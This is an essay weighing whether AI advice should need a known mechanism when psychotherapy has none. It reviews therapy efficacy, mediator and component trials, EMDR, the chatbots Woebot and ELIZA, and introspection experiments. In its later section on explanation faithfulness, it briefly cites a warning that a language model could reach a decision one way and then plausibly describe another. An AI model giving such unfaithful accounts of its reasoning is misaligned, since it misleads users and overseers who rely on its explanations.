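# Requiring a Mechanism for AI Advice When Expert Practice Has None: The Case of Psychotherapy

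## The demand for a mechanism and the charge of inconsistency

Psychotherapy, the treatment of mental distress through conversation with a trained professional, helps many patients, but researchers still disagree about how. AI systems now give people some of the same advice that a therapist would. Regulators often want such advice to come with an explanation of why it works, as do alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. One reply is that respected human experts, such as psychotherapists, could not meet this demand either. The strength of this reply depends on which of several requests people mean by "explain why it works."

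### One piece of advice from two advisors

Suppose a patient with depression has stopped seeing her friends and given up cycling. Her therapist advises her to schedule a few rewarding activities each week and to do them even when she doesn't feel like it. That evening she describes her situation to a chatbot, which gives her the same advice. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a conversation. The advice is part of behavioural activation, a treatment for depression that therapists offer by itself or within cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on a patient's habits of thought and action.

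She could ask either advisor three questions. The first is about the *treatment mechanism*, the causal process by which a diary of bike rides would change her mood. The second is about the *advisor mechanism*, the process inside the therapist or the program that produced the recommendation. The third is about the *rationale*, the reasons the advisor can offer for the recommendation. An advisor can have an answer to any one of these questions but not the other two.

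Therapists have a good rationale for scheduling activities, based on a theory of depression by the psychologist Peter Lewinsohn and his colleagues. In this theory, depressed people do fewer pleasant things, so they feel less pleasure, which lowers their mood and leads them to do even less. Scheduling activities is supposed to reverse this cycle, though therapists add that the pleasure and better mood may take a while. To test whether changes happen in that order, van Genugten, Schuurmans and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Theoretical Framework of Behavioral Activation for Major Depressive Disorder*, followed 240 patients whose CBT mixed face-to-face and online sessions. The patients rated their activities, pleasure and mood on a phone, and the researchers averaged the ratings by week over twelve weeks. Activity, pleasure and mood were correlated within the same week, but no link from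 one week to the next reached statistical significance, so the data could not show that activity comes first and mood follows. The researchers suspect that weekly averages are too coarse to capture the sequence.

Other evidence is more favorable to the theory. In a trial with 313 patients, *Explaining the Efficacy of an Internet-Based Behavioral Activation Intervention for Major Depression* reports that rising activity probably did produce the treatment's effect, after a delay of about four weeks. A smaller study in the British health service, *Early reduction in aversive Pavlovian bias as a mediator of anhedonia improvement*, suggests a different possible mechanism, a change in patients' automatic reactions to the prospect of something unpleasant. Brody, Butt and Renn (2025) note in *Behavioral Activation as a Mechanism of Change in Psychotherapy for Late-Life Depression* that few trials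 of therapy for depression have explicitly investigated treatment mechanisms. So the therapist can give her patient a clear and sensible explanation of why the bike rides should help, but researchers have not yet settled whether it is true.

Some chatbots are in nearly the opposite position. Woebot was a CBT chatbot that used behavioural activation among other techniques, according to a table in *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention*. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported that its maker, Woebot Health, planned to retire it that June. The company said that its writers had composed every line and its clinicians had reviewed them. The program followed a large decision tree, with some machine-learning classifiers to sort what users typed. Apart from those classifiers, an engineer could trace why a given user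 saw a given sentence, but the trace would not explain how an activity such as a bike ride improves mood.

ELIZA is an even purer case, and Weizenbaum (1966) describes it down to its rules. The program imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords and rearranging the user's sentence, so that "I am" followed by anything could come back as "How long have you been" followed by the same words. Anyone who reads the rules knows the advisor's whole mechanism. The rules were not based on a theory of distress, and the program could not have given a reason for any reply. Weizenbaum observed that users who felt understood were supplying the understanding themselves.

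People can also know only the treatment mechanism. When a language model tells someone with scurvy to take vitamin C, biochemists can explain in detail why that will work, but their knowledge doesn't help anyone work out how the model arrived at that advice.

An advisor is *opaque* to people who cannot inspect or follow its mechanism. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller 2025) starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know everything about it that is relevant to what she is trying to find out. Müller distinguishes cases where only the users lack this knowledge, which he calls shallow opacity, from cases where the experts lack it too and cases where even the experts could never obtain it. Woebot's opacity to its users was shallow, since the company could have looked up what they did not know. Much of how a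 large language model works is opaque to its developers as well. The therapist is harder to place because she can report her reasoning, but neither she nor her patient can watch her brain produce the recommendation. She gives a *faithful explanation* if her stated reasons match the process that produced the recommendation. How often therapists or AI systems give faithful explanations is an empirical question.

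Müller also points out that a person who asks "why?" about a decision often wants a justification rather than a causal explanation. Someone whose bank has turned down her credit application wants grounds that could justify the refusal, and a complete causal history of the bank's software might not help her understand it. A rationale is therefore useful in its own right, even when neither mechanism can be determined.

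### Results and mechanisms as grounds for reliance

Suppose the patient cares less about explanations than about whether she should follow the advice. Two kinds of justification could persuade her. An *outcome-based justification* consists of tested results showing that people who followed the advice got better more often than similar people who did not, or that the advisor has a good record. A *mechanism-based justification* consists of knowledge of how the advice works or how the advisor produces it.

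The standard way to test whether a treatment causes an improvement is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign participants to the treatment or to something else, so that the groups differ beforehand only by chance. If the groups then differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, the treatment is the likely cause. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) reports such a trial of the chatbot Woebot. A computer randomly assigned 70 students who reported symptoms of depression and anxiety to either two weeks with the chatbot or a link to an electronic book about depression. Afterwards, the chatbot group averaged 11.1 on a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, and the book group averaged 13.7.

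A gap of 2.5 points means little to a reader who doesn't know the questionnaire, so researchers usually divide the gap by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. The result is a standardised effect size, written as *d*, or as *g* when corrected for small samples. For depression in the Woebot trial, the effect size was 0.44.

An effect of *g* = 0.5 means that the average treated patient ends up half a standard deviation better off than the average patient in the comparison group. Given the spread of scores in the Woebot trial, that is about three points on the questionnaire. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen treated patient would do better than a randomly chosen comparison patient about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 if the treatment had no effect. The statistician Jacob Cohen called 0.5 a medium effect, by which he meant, according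 to *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, a difference that a careful observer could probably see with the naked eye. *How big is the effect of spinal manipulation* compares it to the difference in height between girls of 14 and girls of 18. But *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* calls Cohen's cut-offs arbitrary and notes that a treatment that reliably reduced suicides would matter a great deal even at *d* = 0.1.

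The Woebot result is weak evidence by the standards of such trials. The students knew which group they were in, 31% of the book group dropped out compared with 9% of the chatbot group, and the groups did not differ detectably in anxiety. Even a flawless version of the trial would not have identified the treatment's mechanism. The chatbot group got CBT exercises, daily messages, sympathetic replies and perhaps a stronger expectation of feeling better, and a comparison with a book cannot separate the effects of these.

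Evidence that advice works is also specific to the kind of advisor who delivered it. In *Waiting for a digital therapist*, Grodniewicz and Hohol (2023) describe a mistake in the marketing of mental health chatbots that they call the efficacy overflow argument. It claims that if a chatbot is based on a certain kind of therapy, and there is good evidence for that therapy, then there is good evidence for the chatbot. That doesn't follow, because the evidence may come from trained therapists who saw their patients one to one over many sessions. The patient with the two identical recommendations may therefore have an outcome-based justification for following her therapist but not yet for following the chatbot.

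The contrast between the two sorts of ground goes back at least to Aristotle, who in *Metaphysics* compared healers who have experience but no theory with practitioners who know the causes of what they do. He thought experience was in no way inferior for getting things done. Experienced people even do better than those who have theory without experience, since a physician has to cure Callias or Socrates and not man in general. He did not say that they do better than people who have both. Yet he considered those who know the "why" wiser, and he took their ability to teach, which people with mere experience lack, as a sign of their knowledge. He likened manual workers, who act from habit, to lifeless things that act without knowing what they do, "as fire burns". On this account, a student who wants to learn medicine has a strong reason to prefer the theorist, but a patient who only wants to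 get well has little reason to.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

The charge of inconsistency starts from three claims, each of which looks acceptable by itself:

1. People may rely on advice only if someone knows its mechanism.
2. Nobody knows the mechanism of psychotherapy.
3. People may rely on psychotherapy.

Any two of these rule out the remaining one, so a person who holds all three has to give something up.

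She could give up the general demand for a mechanism. She would then have to accept that something else, presumably results, can sometimes be enough. She could still demand a mechanism where no trials exist, or where current patients differ from those in the trials, but she could no longer reject the chatbot's advice merely because nobody knows its mechanism.

Or she could deny that the mechanism of psychotherapy is a mystery. For behavioural activation she might cite the 313-patient trial. The claim would be much harder to defend for psychotherapy in general. Grodniewicz and Hohol cite an estimate of more than 500 therapeutic approaches, and a dispute about a century old over whether these work through their particular techniques or through *common factors*, features that all therapies share, such as the bond with the therapist and the expectation of improvement. She might lower the standard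 and count a plausible theory with some support as knowledge, but then the chatbot's advice could meet it too. If bike rides improve mood by bringing pleasure, they do so whoever suggested them. The exception is if common factors produce much of the benefit, because then the therapist is part of the treatment, and the same advice from a chatbot is a different treatment.

The last way to avoid inconsistency is to say that people should not rely on psychotherapy either, but hardly anyone will want to say that. Psychological treatments are recommended for depression, as Ekers, Webster and colleagues (2014) note in *Behavioural Activation for Depression*, their review of randomised trials of one such treatment. The same rule would also count against lithium, which psychiatrists have prescribed for decades to steady patients' moods without a settled account of how it works.

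The charge of inconsistency assumes that "mechanism" means the same thing in both cases, but in actual disputes it often doesn't. The ignorance that psychotherapy researchers admit to is mostly about the treatment mechanism, or how a therapy produces its effects. People who worry about AI advice often want to know the advisor mechanism, or how the model produced its recommendation. Someone can consistently require a known advisor mechanism and trust a treatment whose causal route is unclear. To show that she is inconsistent, a critic would have to show that therapists' own judgement is opaque too, and trials of behavioural activation have no bearing on that.

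### Contradiction and unequal treatment

Restricting the rule to AI systems easily removes the contradiction. "People may rely on advice *from an AI system* only if someone knows its mechanism" is compatible with the other two claims. Critics will still call the position incoherent, but they will now mean that it treats like cases differently without a reason.

The principle behind this complaint also goes back to Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001), some philosophers regard unequal treatment of equal cases as irrational because it is inconsistent. Others regard it as a moral failing, since whoever treats people unequally owes them a justification based on objective features of the situation. For AI advice, the moral reading seems more useful because patients could lose a helpful source of advice to an arbitrary rule or be harmed by a lax one.

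[Correction: the last sentence above contains a slip. It should read: "For AI advice the moral reading seems the more useful one: the people with a stake are patients, who could lose a helpful source of advice to an arbitrary rule or come to harm from a lax one."]

Slate Star Codex's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014) illustrates the complaint with Heraclitus, who held that nothing stays the same over time, as a cattle thief. He argues that the cow he took is no longer the cow the rancher bought, yet he expects his bank to recognise him when he withdraws his money. His philosophy may be sound, but he applies it to the rancher's property and not to his own. A regulator who required a mechanism from chatbots and never thought to ask therapists for one would be open to the same suspicion of applying a standard selectively, even if the requirement looked reasonable by itself.

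Showing that someone has a double standard does not show which standard is wrong. Heraclitus could become consistent by giving up his own property or by respecting the rancher's, and the regulator could ask more of therapists or less of chatbots. She could also keep both rules if she can point to a relevant difference between therapists and chatbots. Someone who has contradicted herself, however, has to drop a claim whatever differences she finds.

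The principle of treating like cases alike gives no guidance until someone specifies which differences are relevant, and that is the hard part. A therapist and a language model are alike in that nobody can fully follow how either reaches a recommendation. They differ in how they learned, how many patients a single error can affect, and who is accountable for the harm. According to the *parity argument*, AI systems no more opaque than accepted human experts should not face a stricter demand for explanation. Anyone who wants to keep the stricter demand has to name a difference and show that it affects whether the patient can safely act on the advice.

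## What is known about why psychotherapy works

The charge of inconsistency assumes that psychotherapy works and that nobody knows how. Trials support the first assumption, though they leave some doubt about how well it works. The second is mostly right, but researchers have learned more than it suggests about which parts of a therapy help.

### How well it works

Harrer, Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, pooled 1,029 studies with 85,952 patients across twelve mental health problems. The average benefit varied widely, from *g* = 0.32 for psychosis and 0.34 for suicidal thoughts to 0.73 for depression, 0.95 for social anxiety, 1.18 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 1.25 for phobias. At these sizes, a treated patient picked at random would do better than a comparison patient about 59 times in 100 for psychosis, 70 for depression and 80 for PTSD.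 More than four-fifths of the evidence came from rich Western countries, but therapy did not seem less effective elsewhere.

These averages probably overstate how well psychotherapy works. Many trials compare it with a waiting list, and Harrer and colleagues warn that this may exaggerate its effects relative to ordinary care. *Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression*, which ran 4,281 meta-analyses (analyses that pool many studies) using different reasonable methods, reports larger effects against waiting lists than against other comparisons. People on a waiting list may put off looking for other help because they know treatment is coming.

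Journals may also be more likely to publish trials in which therapy succeeds. For depression, *Does baseline severity interact with the effects of psychotherapy for depression?* (2026) gives an average effect of 0.77 standard deviations across 387 trials, but doesn't settle how much of it is due to selective publication. Replication Index's *How Effective is Psychotherapy for the Treatment of Depression?* (2026) describes a statistical correction that cuts a similar estimate from 0.72 to 0.18. But the correction assumes that small trials report larger effects because of selective publication, when the reason may also be that they offer more intensive treatment. The blog's reanalysis of Western trials gives about 0.5, with most true effects between 0.24 and 0.76, and attributes an extra 0.23 to comparisons with waiting lists. It leaves out the few trials with negative results, which could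 raise the average, but it also leaves out several with implausibly large benefits. Half a standard deviation seems a reasonable guess for depression, though the true figure could be somewhat lower.

Therapy for depression does not seem to have become more effective over time. The clinical psychologist Pim Cuijpers and his team collected 562 trials with 66,361 patients for *Five decades of research on psychological treatments of depression* (2025). According to Xataka On's *50 Years of Research on Depression Therapy Have Revealed a Surprising Truth*, they found "no evidence" that effects had improved. Stricter testing could be hiding real progress, because the team also found that trials have become more rigorous and that trials with a low risk of bias report effects about 0.21 smaller. *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes* (2019) had already noted the lack of improvement,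 and Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers, who wrote it, hoped that research on mechanisms would help. If researchers knew which processes matter most, therapists could concentrate on them.

### What would prove a mechanism

A randomised trial can show that a therapy works without showing how. Cuijpers and colleagues compare this to the link between smoking and lung cancer, which people can establish without knowing what smoke does inside the body. Kazdin (2007) concluded in *Mediators and Mechanisms of Change in Psychotherapy Research* that decades of research had produced no evidence-based explanation of how even the best-studied therapies bring about change.

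Researchers usually start by looking for a *mediator*, a variable that statistically accounts for some or all of a treatment's effect. For example, scheduling bike rides might relieve depression by making patients more active. The traditional test of this theory requires treated patients to improve more than the comparison group and to increase their activity more. Among treated patients, larger increases in activity must go with larger improvements. The advantage of treatment must also shrink once researchers adjust for the change in activity. If a 4-point advantage on a depression questionnaire falls to 1 point after this adjustment, the change in activity statistically accounts for 3 of the 4 points.

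Activity could pass this test without causing any of the improvement. Patients whose mood lifts for some other reason may start going out more. Or a patient who trusts her therapist may schedule more activities and also feel more hopeful, and the hope may help her rather than the activities. Random assignment doesn't rule this out, because researchers randomise who gets the treatment, not who becomes more active.

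Cuijpers and colleagues, drawing on Kazdin, therefore ask for several further kinds of evidence:

- **Time order:** the mediator changes before the symptoms do.
- **Dose-response:** larger changes in the mediator go with larger improvements.
- **No third variable:** nothing else explains both changes. Researchers can never fully establish this by measurement, since they may have failed to measure the thing responsible.
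- **Experimental support:** changing the mediator directly changes the outcome.
- **A theory:** there is a plausible account of why the mediator would help.

The 313-patient trial of behavioural activation offers some evidence about which changes came first, but it tested a whole programme and did not vary activity by itself. Research on CBT has a similar problem. In CBT's theory, patients recover because they learn to correct distorted thoughts. Cuijpers and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 26 studies in which CBT's effects on such thoughts were closely associated with its effects on depression. But other therapies and antidepressants generally changed patients' thinking about as much. A change in thinking may relieve depression however it comes about, or distorted thinking may be just another symptom that fades as people recover.

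Cuijpers and colleagues also discuss a review of 35 studies of 39 possible mediators in therapy for depression. About half of the studies found no mediation, and only 17 met at least four of six standards for good design. Cuijpers and colleagues concluded that no factor, whether specific to one therapy or common to all, had yet been empirically validated as a mechanism.

In *Identifying Functional Mechanisms in Psychotherapy*, Carey, Griffiths and colleagues (2020) looked for explanations of what a biological process does to produce change, and they too found none. This result is weaker than it might seem, because a well-tested psychological explanation could meet Kazdin's standard but not theirs.

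Work from 2026 has added little to what is known about why psychotherapy works. Intensive short-term dynamic psychotherapy aims to help patients stop repressing painful emotions. *Effectiveness and mechanisms of Intensive Short-Term Dynamic Psychotherapy for treatment-resistant depression* reports that the therapy had large effects on both repression and depression, but patients whose repression fell further did not tend to recover more (*r* = 0.03, where 0 means no correlation). General distress at first seemed to account for 54% of the benefit, but the distress measure included a depression scale, and the apparent mediation disappeared when the researchers removed that scale. The study had a moderate sample and few measurements, so it could have missed a real mediator.

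*Potential Mechanisms of Change in Virtual Reality-based Cognitive Behavioural Therapy* compared CBT for paranoia with a virtual reality version and found no difference between the two in any of the mediators it tested. In *What works for whom in outpatient cognitive-behavioral therapy?*, van Alebeek, D'Errico and colleagues (2026) asked 1,050 patients and their 161 therapists what had happened in therapy. Patients' reports of exploring personal meaning predicted improvement best, but patients who are recovering may find their sessions more meaningful. Patients' reports predicted outcomes more consistently than therapists' did, which is one reason to ask how well therapists understand their own work.

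### Specific techniques and common factors

Most schools of therapy attribute their results to their own techniques. Cognitive therapists think they help by changing thoughts, and behavioural therapists by changing behaviour. In 1936 the psychologist Saul Rosenzweig suggested instead that therapies get similar results because they share the ingredients that make them work. He quoted the Dodo in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, who ends a race by declaring that everybody has won, and psychologists still call the claim that therapies get equal results the Dodo bird verdict.

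The most developed theory of common factors is psychologist Bruce Wampold's contextual model. As Cuijpers and colleagues describe it, patient and therapist first form a basic bond, and therapy then helps in three ways. The first is a genuine relationship with a caring person, which may matter most to people who lack good relationships elsewhere. The second is hope, which patients gain from an explanation of their problems and a way to tackle them, so the therapist's rationale is part of the treatment. The third is the specific techniques, which raise expectations and also get patients to do something healthy, such as seeing friends or thinking in more helpful ways.

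Wampold thinks a therapist needs some credible set of techniques, but that several quite different sets could work. He denies that techniques generally work by repairing the particular deficit that each school's theory describes.

Supporters of this view point to studies of the *alliance*, meaning the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. *Improving treatment outcomes for adolescents with borderline personality disorder* cites a meta-analysis of 295 studies that found a correlation of *r* = 0.28 between a stronger alliance and better outcomes, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. Part of this correlation may arise because patients who are improving feel better about their therapists. Newer studies that repeatedly measure both the alliance and symptoms suggest that the alliance may change before symptoms improve, but Cuijpers and colleagues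 point out that something unmeasured could still drive both. A better test would randomly assign some therapists to work on strengthening the alliance, which is ethically difficult but perhaps not impossible.

Some clinicians cite a 1992 pie chart that attributes 30% of patients' improvement to common factors, 15% to specific techniques, 15% to placebo effects and 40% to events outside therapy. Cuijpers and colleagues say no empirical evidence supports these percentages. The chart's author based them on impressions from the literature.

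The other main argument for common factors is that different therapies work equally well, but it isn't clear that they do. Cuijpers and colleagues list a meta-analysis in which CBT and supportive therapy had similar effects on depression, but also one in which eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR) beat CBT for PTSD by 0.43. Defenders of common factors reply that researchers sometimes compare their favourite therapy with a weak version of its rival, or favour it in other ways. Researchers' allegiances do correlate with their results, but EMDR and CBT are both serious treatments, so a weak rival can't explain that difference.

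Trials that find no difference between therapies may have been too small to detect one. Cuijpers and colleagues estimate that the smallest difference that matters to patients with depression is an effect size of about 0.24, and that a trial would need 548 patients to detect it. In 46 trials that compared CBT with another therapy for depression, the average was 52 patients.

Even if much larger trials showed equal results, they would not show that the therapies work in the same way. Depression affects thoughts, behaviour and relationships, and an improvement in any one of these may spread to the others. One patient might begin by questioning her belief that her friends dislike her and another by accepting an invitation, and both could recover equally well for different reasons.

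### Taking therapies apart

A *component trial* tests ingredients more directly. Researchers randomly assign patients to a therapy with or without one of its parts, and if the groups then differ, the part probably contributed. Such a trial can identify an active ingredient, but not what the ingredient changes in the patient.

The best-known example is a 1996 study in which Jacobson and colleagues compared full cognitive therapy for depression with its behavioural activation component. Activation alone treated depression and prevented relapse over two years as well as the full therapy did. This challenged the idea that therapists have to confront patients' negative beliefs directly, and it revived interest in behavioural activation as a standalone treatment.

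Rehm (2009), in *Looking at the Components of Treatment for Depression*, objects that the result does not necessarily show that activation is the essential component of cognitive therapy. This seems right, because patients in both groups also had a therapist, a rationale and a reason to hope, and these could have produced much of the benefit. The trial supports a weaker conclusion, that there is reason to doubt the cognitive techniques added much.

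Even that conclusion depends on whether such trials are large enough. Cuijpers and colleagues discuss a 2019 meta-analysis of 16 component studies of depression treatment, in which full treatments beat treatments with a part missing by an effect size of 0.21. Only one study had enough patients to detect an effect that small, and it found that training in emotion regulation improved CBT. The others had at most 19% of the number required. Only one of the 16 had a low risk of bias. Three studies found that adding behavioural activation to treatment focused on thoughts helped. With so few patients in most trials, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that a component doesn't work.

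A much larger trial, RESiLIENT, has since avoided this problem. *Cognitive behavioral therapy skills via a smartphone app for subthreshold depression* (2025) reports results for 3,936 adults whose symptoms mostly fell short of a diagnosis of major depression. An app taught them one or two of five CBT skills:

- behavioural activation
- cognitive restructuring, or correcting negative thoughts
- problem solving
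- assertion training, or expressing one's wishes without hurting others
- behaviour therapy for insomnia

The researchers used a factorial design, which tests two ingredients at once. In one part of the trial, they assigned people to activation, cognitive restructuring, both or neither. This let them estimate the effect of activation by comparing everyone who learned it with everyone who did not, and do the same for restructuring. Three further parts paired activation with each of the other skills. The trial had twelve groups of about 328 people, including three comparison groups. One of these waited for treatment, one received general health information, and one only filled in a weekly depression questionnaire.

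After six weeks, every skill had reduced depression. The effect was 0.38 for behavioural activation, 0.24 for assertion training and 0.27 for each of the others. Every skill also beat the weekly questionnaire, the toughest comparison for depression, and the smallest difference was 0.16, for problem solving. Their other benefits differed, and insomnia therapy had the largest effect on sleep.

A later analysis separated the effects of the skills from those of everything else in the programme, such as encouraging emails, self-monitoring and the expectation of improvement. At six weeks, these nonspecific influences had an effect of about 0.18. Being on the waiting list seemed to make people worse by about 0.17, which supports the suspicion that waiting lists inflate the apparent benefits of therapy. By week 26 the nonspecific effect was no longer detectable, while the individual skills still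 had effects of 0.22 to 0.34. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the main results.

The researchers argue that their findings conflict with the Dodo bird verdict. If specific techniques made no difference, all five skills should have had the same effects, and learning two should have been no better than learning one. At week 26, two skills were slightly better than one, by 0.08. But the trial compared lessons in an app, not complete therapies. Its participants had mild symptoms, rated themselves and knew what they were receiving. They also had no therapist, so the trial could not measure how much the relationship with a therapist contributes. It does show that people can get some of the benefit of CBT skills without a therapist.

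### A therapy that works and a theory in dispute

EMDR is a harder case, because its most distinctive ingredient may not be necessary. As *Synergizing strengths of four trauma-focused treatments in a highly intensive integrated program* describes it, the patient concentrates on the most disturbing image of a traumatic memory, and the beliefs and feelings that go with it, while doing another task, usually following the therapist's hand with her eyes. She then reports what came up, and they repeat the exercise. Nijdam and Olff (2016), in *Erasing memory traces of trauma with eye movement desensitization and reprocessing therapy*, count EMDR among the first-line treatments for PTSD, along with trauma-focused CBT.

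Researchers have proposed several explanations for the eye movements. According to *Degrading traumatic memories with eye movements*, the first was that they increase communication between the two halves of the brain, but two studies of brain activity found no increase. Another was that they trigger an alert, exploratory state followed by relaxation. Changes in heart rate and skin conductance fit this idea, but faster breathing does not. *How Does Eye Movement Desensitization and Reprocessing Therapy Work?* covers 87 studies of these and other proposals.

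The leading psychological explanation of EMDR concerns working memory, our limited capacity to hold and process information over short periods. Recalling a trauma and tracking a hand compete for that capacity, so the patient recalls the trauma less vividly and with less emotion. If so, other demanding tasks should work too. Wadji, Martin-Soelch and Camos (2022), in *Can working memory account for EMDR efficacy in PTSD?*, reviewed 11 studies and concluded that the evidence supports this explanation. In several of them, counting or playing Tetris made disturbing memories less vivid or less emotional, as eye movements did.

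The evidence looks weaker when judged by the requirements for a mechanism. On dose-response, a more demanding task weakened a learned fear response more in one study, but in another, how demanding the task was did not predict how much less vivid a memory became. Six of the 11 studies used healthy volunteers. In two studies with a later test, the effect did not seem to last, whereas the effect of a PTSD treatment must last.

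The largest study of patients in the review also raises a problem for the theory. It randomly assigned 139 people with PTSD to recall their trauma while following the therapist's moving hand, looking at a still hand, or having no particular visual focus. Scores on a standard PTSD interview fell by 35.8, 40.5 and 31.0 points respectively. Looking at a hand helped more than having no particular focus, but the study found no difference between a moving hand and a still one. Wadji and colleagues count both as a second task that competes for memory. Yet in another of their studies, staring at a motionless dot was the control condition, meant to involve no competing task. The theory is hard to test if much the same activity can count as a competing task in one study and as the absence of one in another.

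Uncertainty about how EMDR works doesn't make it ineffective. A patient with PTSD can have good reason to choose it even if she doubts every explanation her therapist gives for the eye movements.

### How far psychotherapy lacks a mechanism

Nobody has traced and tested the whole process by which a therapist's advice leads to a patient's recovery. If knowing a mechanism requires that, then nobody knows the mechanism of any psychotherapy, but people may not know how smoking causes lung cancer either. Cuijpers and colleagues quote a researcher who doubted that anyone would ever map every detail of how smoking causes the disease, even though scientists had identified many of the carcinogens in tobacco.

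The mechanism is better understood for some therapies than for others. The Paediatric Autism Communication Therapy coaches parents of young autistic children using videos of parent and child playing together. Green (2025), in *Mechanistic trials, therapy and developmental science*, describes how it should work. Parents learn to respond more closely to what their child is trying to communicate, the child starts more exchanges, and the child's social communication then improves in other settings. Assessors coded the first two steps from video without knowing which families had received the therapy. In the trials, the increase in exchanges that children started accounted statistically for later improvements, including at long-term follow-up. Green reports that this knowledge helped his team adapt the therapy for use by non-specialists.

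The researchers randomised the therapy but not how often children started exchanges, so a third variable could still explain some of the association. Even so, they have a theory, evidence about the order of events and measurements of the intermediate steps. For behavioural activation, researchers have strong evidence that the component helps and mixed evidence about why. For EMDR, they have good evidence for the package and reason to doubt that the task has to involve eye movements. Someone who requires a known mechanism before relying on advice therefore has to say how much of the causal process must be known. Behavioural activation would meet a requirement that some component has passed a controlled test, but no psychotherapy now in use would meet a requirement that the complete causal process is known.

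## How accurately therapists and AI systems explain their own judgements

People who cannot find out how a treatment works may still want to know why their advisor recommended it. Suppose the therapist in the opening example says she suggested bike rides because her patient had given up things she used to enjoy. This could be true of the patient and a good reason for the advice, but not what prompted it. Perhaps the therapist had just attended a workshop on behavioural activation and would have recommended it to anyone she saw that week. The chatbot could also give this reason without it being what prompted its advice.

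### How to test an explanation

An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the judgement, and plausible if it satisfies a listener. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, warns against treating plausibility as evidence of faithfulness, because a system could reach a decision in one way and then convincingly describe another. Asking patients or experts if an explanation sounds right therefore can't establish whether it is faithful.

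The most direct test is to change one factor, keep the rest of the case the same, and see whether the judgement changes and whether the advisor mentions the factor. For example, researchers could send a randomly chosen half of a group of therapists to the workshop, then ask the whole group to recommend a treatment for the same patient. If the workshop doubled the number who recommended behavioural activation and nobody mentioned the workshop, some of their explanations left out an important cause. The researchers still wouldn't know which explanations, because many of those therapists would have recommended activation anyway.

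Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because an advisor can name the right factor by guessing. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third credited his hint. But Maier had first shown some participants a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said that it had helped and the swinging cord had not. The people who correctly credited the swinging cord may also have been picking a likely cause.

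Another test of whether an advisor is guessing at her own reasons compares her with an outsider who sees the same information and decisions. If the outsider can identify the reasons equally well, the advisor may be inferring them the same way. If the advisor does better, she probably has some private knowledge of her own thinking.

### What people know about their own choices

Nisbett and Wilson ran several experiments of the first kind. In the best known, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when an interviewer asked whether it had mattered, almost everyone said it hadn't.

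In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name things such as a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the frequency of the answers they hinted at, such as the brand Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mother used Tide. Students also made the opposite mistake. After reading a scene from a novel, they said that particular passages had affected its emotional impact, but removing those passages had made no detectable difference.

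Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements by applying general theories about what causes what, rather than by observing how they reached them. They argued that these explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. On this view, a therapist trained in behavioural activation will cite her patient's inactivity as the reason for her advice, because her training makes it the obvious one. She may often be right, but she would give the same explanation if the real cause were a workshop she had attended.

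These experiments compared groups, so they could not show which shoppers had been influenced by position. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a method that could detect errors by individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times for each participant, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants immediately noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%). Including the swaps they later said they had noticed, the total was no more than 26%.

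Some participants justified the choice with features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. On average, their explanations were as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. A few described the face they had originally picked, so some explanations may have kept a trace of the real reasons. Hall (2010) reports a similar result for the taste of jam and the smell of tea. People detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the two flavours were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

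The experiments show that people can give fluent, sincere reasons for a choice they never made. Therapists would presumably notice if someone swapped their treatment plans, because those matter more to them than a stranger's face or a jam sample. But a therapist's fluency and sincerity are still poor evidence that her explanation is faithful.

Critics have challenged the more sweeping conclusion that people don't know their own minds. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article on the stockings experiment, argues that this conclusion rests on confusing a mental process with its causes. A shopper might accurately report that she compared the fabrics and thought the last pair felt smoothest, without knowing why it did. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it doesn't help much with advice. A patient who asks why her therapist chose behavioural activation would want to know about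 the workshop even if the therapist had accurately described her own train of thought.

The strongest evidence for self-knowledge comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent or two films, described by nine attributes such as size or the quality of the kitchen. They then said how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers used statistical models to estimate the weights from the choices. The correlation between reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Decision scientists who heard about the design had predicted an average of 0.44 for homes.

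Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person to infer the weights accurately. These outsiders' correlations were lower than the participants' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which suggests that the participants were not just inferring their reasons from their behaviour.

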